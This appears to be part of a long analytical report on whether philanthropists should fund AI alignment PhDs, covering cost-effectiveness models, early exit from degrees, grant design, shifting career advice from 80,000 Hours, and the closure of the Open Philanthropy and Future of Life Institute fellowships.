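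Staff time may be scarcer than money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, claims that philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, and that too few people can vet the opportunities. Coefficient's capacity-building team has 11 staff and gave away over $150 million in 2025, or about 17 working days per million. Two people who spent a month choosing twelve PhD students for $3 million would use about 14 days per million, so a PhD scheme doesn't take an unusual amount of staff time if the students are chosen only once.

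### The Center for AI Safety's model

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, commissioned a more elaborate comparison and published it in 2023. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to fool them). A more able researcher, or one working on a more relevant topic, produces more than one QARY a year.

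The model includes two hypothetical grants for research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. Paying a scientist $500,000 for one year yields 84 QARYs, or 170 per million dollars. Paying a PhD student $250,000 over five years yields 8.7, or 35 per million.

A reply under the post explains the arithmetic. Both people have ten times the average ability and work on a topic ten times as relevant as robustness, so both start at 100. A small discount for time and productivity reduces the scientist to 84. The student is about half as productive as she will be at her peak, counts as a tenth of a scientist, works for five years and loses about half the value to discounting. Multiplying 100 by 0.5, 0.1, 5 and 0.5 gives 12.5, and more exact inputs give between 8 and 9.

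Counting a PhD student as a tenth of a scientist lowers the student's value in the model more than any other factor, but it is a weaker argument against PhDs than it seems because the model also counts an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. A funder who can hire an established scientist for $500,000 should probably do so, but a 23-year-old choosing between a PhD and an engineering job isn't an established scientist on either path.

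The model also assumes that without the grant, both people would do research irrelevant to safety. A grant to a student whose supervisor already works on alignment would therefore score close to zero.

The post uses a discount rate of 20% a year, so research done in five years is worth about a third as much as research done today. The rate is this high because new research fields often grow exponentially at first, and people who join early have more influence on their direction. According to the post, 30% is also plausible, and shorter timelines would raise the rate. A five-year median timeline implies about a 13% chance each year of AI arriving, which alone would raise the rate from 20% to 30%.

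The model's largest omission is everything the student does after her funding ends. For undergraduates, the model includes later careers, which is partly why their research stipends score 340 QARYs per million. The 340 and the 35 therefore aren't comparable.

The model's other numbers allow a rough correction. It values a PhD graduate at about 0.67 of a scientist on average, counting the few who become professors, each worth ten scientists. With the same ability and topic as before, a graduate would produce about 67 QARYs a year. At a 20% discount rate, her later career would be worth about 98 QARYs today, assuming that she always works at full productivity and never leaves the field. If the grant caused a little over a third of that, the PhD would match the scientist's 170 per million. At a 30% discount rate, the later career is worth only about 32, and the PhD falls just short of the scientist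 even if the grant gets credit for all of it. So on this model, the choice between a PhD student and a scientist depends on whether the right discount rate is nearer 20% or 30%, and nobody can measure that rate precisely.

The inputs are not much more reliable than that. The post says most of them were "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought" and then adjusted for consistency. One commenter couldn't find the tenfold ability figure in the published code. That figure cancels out in a comparison of the student with the scientist, but not in a comparison of either with an undergraduate programme.

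### Leaving early

A PhD grant would be less risky if students could leave when the evidence changed. Lawsen's remark that it is easier to drop out of a PhD than into one is true mainly because of the admissions calendar. Someone who leaves a job in January 2029 to do a doctorate has missed most of that year's deadlines, so she will probably start in autumn 2030. Someone who leaves a doctorate can start work as soon as she finds a job. An applicant can also decline an offer, and *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* advises telling the prospective adviser early if she is likely to do so.

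The value of the option to leave early depends on how much warning the student gets. Suppose transformative AI arrives four years after she enrols, and v is 0.5. She would have done four years' worth of work in a job, but does only two if she stays in the PhD. If she sees transformative AI coming and leaves after two years, she does three years' worth, which recovers half of what she lost by enrolling. If she gets no warning, she stays and recovers nothing.

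Students also leave less readily than this suggests. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* describes people who should quit but don't, because they feel they would be failing, letting others down or taking a huge risk. Before starting a PhD, its author resolved to reconsider at a set point, and says this made the decision easier. One reader objected that a doctorate is the easiest source of research funding for someone without one, and that people can do fellowships while enrolled. Doing fellowships while enrolled works best for students whose supervisors tolerate absences.

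A supervisor puts the most work into a student during the first two years and gets most of the benefit later, so the end of year two is the worst time for the supervisor to lose a student. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* warns that dropping out may upset the adviser and have bad second-order effects for the safety community. A professor who has lost two alignment students to companies may well decide not to take a third. The funder can reduce the harm by letting the supervisor keep six months of the departing student's funding, about $25,000 at Birmingham prices, to bring in a replacement.

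Foreign students have the least freedom to leave, because a student visa normally depends on being enrolled. Someone who quits an American PhD needs an employer willing to sponsor her, and usually needs one quickly. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* lists several years of stable employment as an advantage of the degree for people whose visa problems rule out other jobs. Yet a private grant often makes the most difference for these students, since NSF won't fund them and UKRI caps their numbers, so a funder can't count on the students it helps most being able to leave easily.

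Judging by completion statistics, PhD students in general seem to leave often. At the completion rate projected for England across all subjects, twelve grants would produce about nine graduates within seven years.

AI companies can pay alignment students far more than a funder can. The lowest salary in OpenAI's range for alignment researchers, $295,000, is more than five times MIT's stipend. Anthropic's fellowship pays at a rate of about $200,000 a year. Doubling MIT's stipend would cost a foundation more than $50,000 a year per student, and the OpenAI job would still pay nearly three times the doubled stipend. One commenter under Lawsen's post gave the difference in pay as a big reason not to do a PhD.

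Leaving a PhD can also be a good result. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Marius Hobbhahn paused his doctorate to do MATS, concluded there that nobody was building tests for deceptive AI, and founded Apollo Research. A funder that measured success by completed theses would have recorded the pause as a problem. It makes more sense for funders to ask students who leave where they went, and to count only departures from the field as losses.

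### Designing the grant

The simplest way to allow for exit is to renew the grant every year. If the foundation funded twelve students at Birmingham with $3 million and four left after two years, it would keep about $607,000, enough for eight postdoc-years or fifteen places at MATS. If it had paid the whole grant in advance, it would have to ask for that money back. But even one day of staff time per student per year for renewals would add 16 days per million dollars over the degree, more than doubling the work of running the scheme.

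Who can end the grant also matters. If the foundation can stop paying because its view of timelines has changed, the student bears the risk of that change, and a sensible applicant will value the offer less or turn it down. Departments that guarantee funding, as MIT's does, would protect the student, but the grant adds the least there. A fairer grant would let the student leave at any time and require the foundation to give a year's notice before it stops paying.

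NSF offers a milder form of flexibility. Its fellowship pays $37,000 a year to the student and $16,000 to the university for three years out of five, or $159,000 in total. Each year, fellows choose whether to draw the money or go "on reserve", when NSF pays nothing. They need another source of money, such as an assistantship, for the other two years. They must also stay enrolled full-time throughout, so they can't pause the degree. An alignment funder could let students pause both the funding and the degree at almost no cost.

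**Two-year awards for existing students** shorten the wait until graduation. A student entering her fourth year in autumn 2027 would graduate in 2029. On a five-year median timeline, she has a 76% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives, compared with 50% for a new student. With v = 0.5, the break-even multiplier falls from 1.5 to 1.2. At Birmingham prices the award costs about $101,000, and it reaches people NSF doesn't, since second-year students can't apply to NSF. The award can't affect whether a student enrols, so it has to work by changing her topic, and the main risk is that she relabels the thesis she was already writing. If she does switch, a supervisor who knows nothing about alignment may be little help.

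**Grants for the final year** have even better odds, with an 87% chance that the student finishes in time and a multiplier of about 1.1. In the US, the risk is that the department would have paid for that year anyway. Britain has a funding gap, because UKRI's funding can run out after three and a half years while many students take four or more. At the current minimum stipend, a full extra year would cost £21,805, or $29,000, less than any researcher-year in the table. A funder should reserve these grants for students with a specific unfinished result, because otherwise the money will mostly go to students who are slow to finish their theses.

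**Paid leave for a placement** lets a student spend three to six months at a company, a non-profit or a government institute without giving up her place. Universities can often use UKRI training grants to pay for placements with industry. The placement gives her access to models and usage data, and lets her and the employer find out whether they suit each other. AI companies pay their interns well, so a foundation that paid for placements there would mostly be saving the companies money. Non-profits and small institutes have less to spend, so a foundation's money could make more difference there. Some students won't come back, which is a problem only if the supervisor hadn't expected it.

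**Computing top-ups** suit students whose stipends someone else pays. The Future of Life Institute's fellowship includes $10,000 for research costs. If renting a powerful GPU costs $2.50 an hour (an assumed price), that buys 4,000 hours, or about 400 runs of the ten-hour training job Karvonen and colleagues used for their system. For what it costs to fund one Birmingham student, a funder could give five students $10,000 a year each for five years. Because the students are already enrolled, the funder needs to check only whether they are short of computing. It should still be selective, since a mathematician would have no use for the money and a student with free credits from a company might not need it.

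Shorter European degrees save money more reliably than they save time, so they are less of a bargain than their price suggests. Assuming a five-year median for transformative AI, a British student who takes three and a half years has a 62% chance of finishing before it arrives, with a multiplier of 1.3. If she takes four and a half years, which isn't unusual, the chance falls to 54% and the multiplier rises to 1.4, close to the American figure. She usually needs a master's degree first. According to UKRI's guidance, some training grants let universities vary the length of a studentship, so a foundation that co-funded places could ask for a length that suits the project.

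Postdocs are the obvious alternative for a funder in a hurry. At Birmingham, a postdoc costs 41% more per year than a doctoral student, but works full-time on research and needs no courses. If a postdoc's year is worth at least 1.5 times a student's, the postdoc is the better buy on research alone. The Future of Life Institute funds postdocs too, and Harvard's *Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety* lists a mentor's written commitment to support the applicant as a condition. The mentor is typically a professor. PhD schemes could copy this condition, which would take the professor ten minutes to meet and would show the funder whether anyone has agreed to supervise the student.

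A foundation can also pay the supervisor. Suppose $40,000 a year (an invented figure) frees a professor from teaching one course, and she uses the time to supervise another alignment student whose stipend the department covers. The foundation gets a doctoral student for less than the Birmingham price, without waiting until the 2030s for a new supervisor to qualify. The arrangement fails if she spends the time on something else or the department has no stipend to offer. Before paying, the foundation should ask her which students she turned away last year and why.

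## How have funders and career advisers changed their guidance since 2022?

Students applying for alignment PhDs this December have fewer possible funders than those who applied in 2021. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) seems to have chosen its last class of PhD fellows in April 2022, and the Future of Life Institute isn't taking applications this autumn. Career advice has changed less than funding has. 80,000 Hours still treats a PhD as the normal route to leading research, though its newest advice is mostly about getting into the field within months.

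### The older reviews

In *Machine Learning PhDs*, a June 2017 review for 80,000 Hours, Richard Batty wrote that he thought machine learning was one of the best PhD subjects for someone with a quantitative background who wanted to do good. Graduates could work on technical safety, which was short of people, or go into AI policy, where the degree would give them credibility. If neither worked out, they could earn a lot in industry and give some of it away. Batty thought research posts in universities and companies required a PhD, but that the degree probably wasn't worth the time for other industry jobs.

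He counted the length of the degree as a drawback, but mainly for the student. A PhD takes four to six years, and someone who drops out loses most of its value, so he considered it riskier than options that bring benefits sooner. None of his three drawbacks was that powerful AI might arrive before the student graduates. He worried instead that machine learning might progress more slowly than people expected and leave fewer jobs.

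The case for skipping the PhD is older than ChatGPT and the short timelines that followed it. In November 2018, 80,000 Hours interviewed Daniel Ziegler, who had dropped out of a machine learning PhD at Stanford, prepared for about six weeks and got a job at OpenAI. Ziegler thought many other people might be able to do the same. The other guest, Catherine Olsson, had left a PhD in computational neuroscience to become a research engineer at Google Brain.

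By late 2021, 80,000 Hours was recommending a PhD as the usual route into AI safety research. Its *AI Safety researcher career review*, shared by co-founder Todd (2021), said the first step was "usually to pursue a PhD in machine learning at a good school", because research roles in universities and at DeepMind would probably require one and made up a large fraction of the best positions. Engineers could do a master's or train in industry instead. The review also described funding as plentiful, including for PhDs, and said the field mainly lacked people who could use it.

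Its examples didn't match the recommendation very well, since none of the three people it profiled (Ziegler, Olsson and Chris Olah) had finished a PhD. Olah doesn't have an undergraduate degree and started at Google Brain as an intern.

### The 2023 review

80,000 Hours narrowed its recommendation of PhDs in 2023. It now calls a PhD "practically the default" for people who want to lead research, mainly because students practise setting and carrying out their own agenda. It tells everyone else that many technical research roles don't require one, and that people who mainly want to carry out research can often prepare better by working as engineers. The page isn't entirely consistent, because 80,000 Hours also writes, in a passage about testing your fit, that many research roles, "but definitely not all", will require a PhD.

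The review also has a section on timelines, which the 2017 and 2021 reviews lacked. According to its heading, the choice doesn't depend much on timelines, and the reasons given are much the same as Lawsen's. It advises students to stop worrying about delay and think about which long-term path to pursue and how a particular offer would help.

In August 2026, the 80,000 Hours page still included that section and still said that AI could plausibly transform society "by the end of the 2030s". 80,000 Hours has edited the page since the AI Security Institute took its current name in February 2025, because the page uses that name, but it kept the advice on PhDs.

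The 80,000 Hours podcast also aired the opposite advice in 2023. Jan Leike, then leading alignment research at OpenAI, said people didn't need a PhD to enter the field, and that he wasn't sure someone starting one would have enough time. "You should just go work on the problem now," he said. That August, Tyler Johnston quoted him in a comment on Todd's post and suggested adding something about the downsides of a PhD on plausible timelines.

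It's too early to say whether Leike was right. A student who started a PhD in autumn 2023 despite his advice is now in their fourth year and will probably graduate in 2028 or 2029.

### The advice in 2026

80,000 Hours later reorganised its work around the risks from AI. In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus*, it called this a bet that might not succeed and accepted that some people would disagree because they had different timelines. So it let timelines influence its own strategy while still telling students that timelines didn't matter much for PhDs. These positions are compatible, since choosing a focus for dozens of staff is more like a funder's decision than a student's.

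Todd published a new book of career advice in May 2026 and discussed it in an interview with Qureshi (2026). He set out three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argued that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest. He said the right timing depends partly on career stage, because a new graduate has far less influence today than a senior official. He also said he had been "pretty shocked" in February to hear forecasters with good track records give a 10% chance that AI would start to automate AI research in 2026. He cited Anthropic's Jack Clark, who put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028, and said many people at AI companies hold similar views.

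To move into AI risk within months, Todd advises people to do some core reading, perhaps take a short course, decide whether they suit operations, policy, communications or technical work, and talk to people at the organisations they'd like to join. He then advises applying widely, including to what Qureshi calls a growing number of fellowships, and producing a piece of work to show employers. For more detail, the interview recommends "How to get into AI safety in 3 months", a guide by Matt Beard, an adviser at 80,000 Hours. Beard's steps are much the same and don't include a PhD.

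The published summary of the interview doesn't mention PhDs either. Todd's point about career stage could be an argument for one, since a 22-year-old has little influence to lose by spending five years in training. But most of his advice is for a much wider audience than prospective PhD students. He says organisations often report that their biggest shortage is operations staff, and he wants more people in communications and government. Lawyers, historians and economists are on the list of specialists the field needs.

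The field has also grown a lot since 2022. Todd said on the SuperDataScience podcast (*How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era*) that about a thousand people now do technical AI safety research, and that the number has probably been growing by 30–40% a year. This is consistent with growth from 300 people in 2022, which works out to about 35% a year. He still considers the field neglected, because somewhere between 100,000 and a million people are working to make AI more capable. He added that other risks from AI are even more neglected than alignment research, a point he didn't emphasise in 2021.

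### How much did the advice on PhDs change?

| Date | Who should do a PhD | Dropping out | AI timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Anyone who wants a research post in academia or industry | Loses most of the value | Not listed as a drawback |
| November 2021 | Usually the first step, except for engineers | Not discussed, though two of the three examples had left a PhD | Not linked to the choice |
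| 2023, and still in August 2026 | The default for research leads; many other roles don't need one | Relatively easy | Don't matter much |
| May 2026 (Todd's interview) | No advice | No advice | Three scenarios to weigh against career stage |

The advice to future research leads has hardly changed in nine years. The 2021 review recommended a PhD as the "usual first step" for people who eventually wanted to lead safety research, and a PhD is still the default for them. The advice to engineers hasn't changed much either, since Batty already thought they didn't need the degree.

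In 2021, 80,000 Hours assumed that a large share of the best jobs required a doctorate. By 2023 it also described an alternative route to leading research through contributor roles, which fits the main companies' recent job adverts.

The most striking reversal is that the 2023 review treats the possibility of dropping out as a reason to worry less, while Batty treated it as a reason for caution. Both can be right, because a student who leaves in year three loses the credential but keeps the skills, and the credential matters less if employers don't ask for it. Losing it would have mattered much more in 2017.

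The advice on timelines is the most outdated. If Clark's 60% estimate is right, a student starting in 2027 has at most a 40% chance of graduating before AI research is automated. Her break-even multiplier would then be at least 2.5, or at least 1.75 with v = 0.5. A student who takes Clark's estimate seriously can't also believe that timelines don't matter much, though Todd didn't endorse the estimate and some alignment work may still matter after AI research is automated.

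80,000 Hours has added a lot of advice on routes faster than a PhD and kept its old advice on PhDs, and nobody there seems to have published an attempt to reconcile the two. It has not said it advises against PhDs, though someone who reads only its newest material could easily conclude that it does.

### Two PhD schemes that stopped

Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship funded doctoral students in machine learning. The first class had seven students, chosen from more than 180 applicants, according to Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018). The last class had eleven, and Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022) puts that class's cost at about $1.84 million over five years.

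In the final call for its AI Fellowship, in October 2021, Open Philanthropy offered current and incoming students up to five years of support, with the possibility of renewal. The award included a stipend of $40,000 a year plus tuition and fees (Bergal, 2021, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*). Open Philanthropy also invited people who already had funding to apply if they liked the fellowship's mission and community.

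According to *Technical PhD Fellowships*, the Future of Life Institute's similar scheme pays tuition and fees for five years, a $40,000 stipend at American, British and Canadian universities, and $10,000 for research expenses. The stipend is the same as Open Philanthropy's was in 2021 and well above the British minimum, but more than $12,000 below what MIT now pays doctoral fellows.

| Class | New Open Philanthropy fellows | Total cost | Cost per fellow | New Future of Life Institute fellows |
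|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1.14 million | $162,000 | – |
| 2019 | 8 | $2.33 million | $291,000 | – |
| 2020 | 10 | $2.30 million | $230,000 | – |
| 2021 | 4 | $1.00 million | $250,000 | – |
| 2022 | 11 | $1.84 million | $167,000 | 8 |
| 2023 | None | – | – | 2 |
| 2024 | None | – | – | 2 |
| 2025 | None | – | – | 2 |
| 2026 | None | – | – | 3 |

These two funders made 19 new awards in 2022 and two in 2023. Open Philanthropy's 40 fellows cost about $8.6 million, an average of $215,000 each. That wouldn't cover five years even at Birmingham's current prices, so many were probably partway through their degrees when they won the award.

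The schemes didn't close for lack of applicants. Open Philanthropy received more than 380 applications for its 2020 class and chose its four 2021 fellows from 397 applicants.

Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published a reason for ending its fellowship, or even clearly announced that it had ended. The Future of Life Institute has been more open but has explained little. It closed its last round on 21 November 2025 and says it is pausing to reflect on the programme and "reassess its direction". According to the institute's *Fellowships*, the pause also covers its postdoctoral awards and its PhD fellowships in US–China AI governance. The institute gives no date for reopening.

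The institute also added an unusual condition to the award. Fellows acknowledge its view that joining a company that is racing to build AGI without pushing for strong binding regulation does net harm to humanity, even on a safety team. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as such companies. Fellows agree that if they take such a job within two years of finishing, they will give half of their gross pay, including stock, to a charity. A fellow at the bottom of OpenAI's salary range for alignment researchers would give away $147,500 a year. She would keep the same amount before tax, more than three times her old stipend, so the condition probably deters people who care about the institute's reasons more than it deters people who care about money.

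### What funders pay for now

Coefficient Giving has far more money for AI safety than the old fellowship ever used. Its technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. That would have paid for the final class of PhD fellows about 80 times over. (The capacity-building team gives the same figure for its own grants that year, so the two together may have spent over $300 million.)

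Doctoral students can still get some of this money through a Coefficient programme that, according to the grant directory Granted AI, is open to researchers at any stage. Applicants send a 300-word expression of interest and hear back within two weeks, and Coefficient decides on full proposals about two months later. The research has to involve large language models or produce insights that carry over to them, so a student writing a thesis like Turner's might struggle to qualify. Professors can also apply, and may use their grants to pay students. Philanthropy may therefore support more alignment PhDs than fellowship lists show, but Coefficient doesn't seem to publish a count.

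Funding for short training has grown quickly. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* reports that Open Philanthropy gave ARENA about $318,000 in July 2024 and about $1.04 million six months later. The stated purpose of both grants was to help people learn machine learning engineering so that they could contribute to alignment in technical roles. By contrast, Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022) describes students chosen for academic excellence, careful reasoning and an interest in making AI's long-term impact central to their research. The money therefore moved from likely research leads towards likely contributors.

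MATS has taken 631 researchers since late 2021, while the two PhD schemes together have supported 57 since 2018. Comparing headcounts exaggerates the difference in scale, because 57 awards of up to five years fund at most 285 years of a student's time, while 631 places of 12 weeks come to about 145 years before extensions. Coefficient also uses MATS to train grantmakers. These fellows help investigate grants and look for new projects to fund, including new organisations.

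AI companies have also begun funding training. Anthropic's fellowship pays £2,310 a week in Britain, so a fellow earns more in ten weeks than the minimum stipend for a British doctoral student provides in a year. More than 40% of its first cohort later joined the company full-time, according to Granted. In December 2023, OpenAI offered doctoral students one-year awards of $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and other research expenses. The team behind those awards broke up in May 2024.

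At least one new PhD scheme has opened since 2022. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can work well with each other and with people, chose its first PhD fellows in 2025. Its announcement, *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, reports 177 applications. By contrast, the NSF, a US public funder, expects to award far fewer graduate fellowships in its current round than in the last.

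### Why the funders may have changed

A shortage of money in 2022 may explain why Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) stopped offering its PhD fellowship, and the timing fits well. It advertised the 2022 class in October 2021, so the next call would have gone out in October 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had promised large sums for work on AI risk, went bankrupt that November. Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value during the year, and much of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. These events gave Open Philanthropy a good reason to avoid new five-year commitments. But they don't explain why the fellowship never came back, since another class the size of the last one would cost about 1% of what Coefficient's technical team gave away in 2025.

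It doesn't explain the Future of Life Institute's pause in 2026 either, since money for AI safety is plentiful now. The number of fellows fell from eight to two at about the right time, but the institute hasn't said why it chose so few.

Neither funder has cited shorter timelines as a reason for its changes, though most people would guess that explanation. The Future of Life Institute chose three new PhD fellows for 2026, who could be studying until 2031, and then paused both its PhD and postdoctoral awards. If its only concern were the length of PhDs, it would have made sense to keep the postdocs. Shorter timelines would explain Coefficient's move towards short courses, but so would other things. Some grantmakers there probably do think PhDs take too long, given how far forecasts have shortened since 2022, but they could have wanted faster programmes for years before that.

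**Time spent choosing people.** Open Philanthropy had to assess 397 applications to award about $1 million in 2021. If each took half an hour (an invented figure), reading them once would have taken 25 working days, before any interviews. Coefficient's capacity-building team now spends less time than that on a whole million dollars of grants. A grant of the same size to ARENA needs one investigation, and ARENA then chooses the participants. A funder that is short of grantmakers could easily prefer to fund an organisation, even if it thought the individual PhD students were just as good. However, Open Philanthropy could have paid a university or non-profit to select the PhD students, so this can't be the whole explanation.

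The growth in jobs that don't require a PhD probably explains the change in advice better than it explains the change in grants. The 2021 review recommended the degree because research roles at universities and DeepMind required it, and 80,000 Hours qualified the recommendation once there were more other ways into the field. New jobs also make short courses more useful to a funder, because a course achieves little if no one will hire its graduates. But they don't make PhDs worse in absolute terms, because companies and institutes that hire hundreds of contributors will also need people to lead them.

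Open Philanthropy invited students who already had funding to apply, which suggests that its aim was partly to build a community and encourage interest in AI's long-term effects, as well as to fund extra places. If its staff later decided that good machine learning students would be funded anyway, closing the scheme was reasonable. The Future of Life Institute also paused its scheme, although it had asked existing students to show that they wouldn't otherwise have money for this research. The argument that students would be funded anyway was also stronger in 2022, before American departments lost federal grants.

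The Future of Life Institute's condition on jobs suggests that it worries about where graduates go, which has little to do with how long a PhD takes. Johannes Treutlein, one of its 2022 fellows, has worked at Anthropic since 2024, which the institute would now count as a harmful move. Most new American computing PhDs go into industry, so a funder that objects to the leading AI companies has to expect many of its best graduates to join them. The institute's 2022 class also includes Alexander Pan, who worked on LatentQA, and Zhijing Jin, who is already an assistant professor at Toronto with a lab that publishes on AI safety. The institute says it is immensely proud of its fellows, so it may just want more people like Jin.
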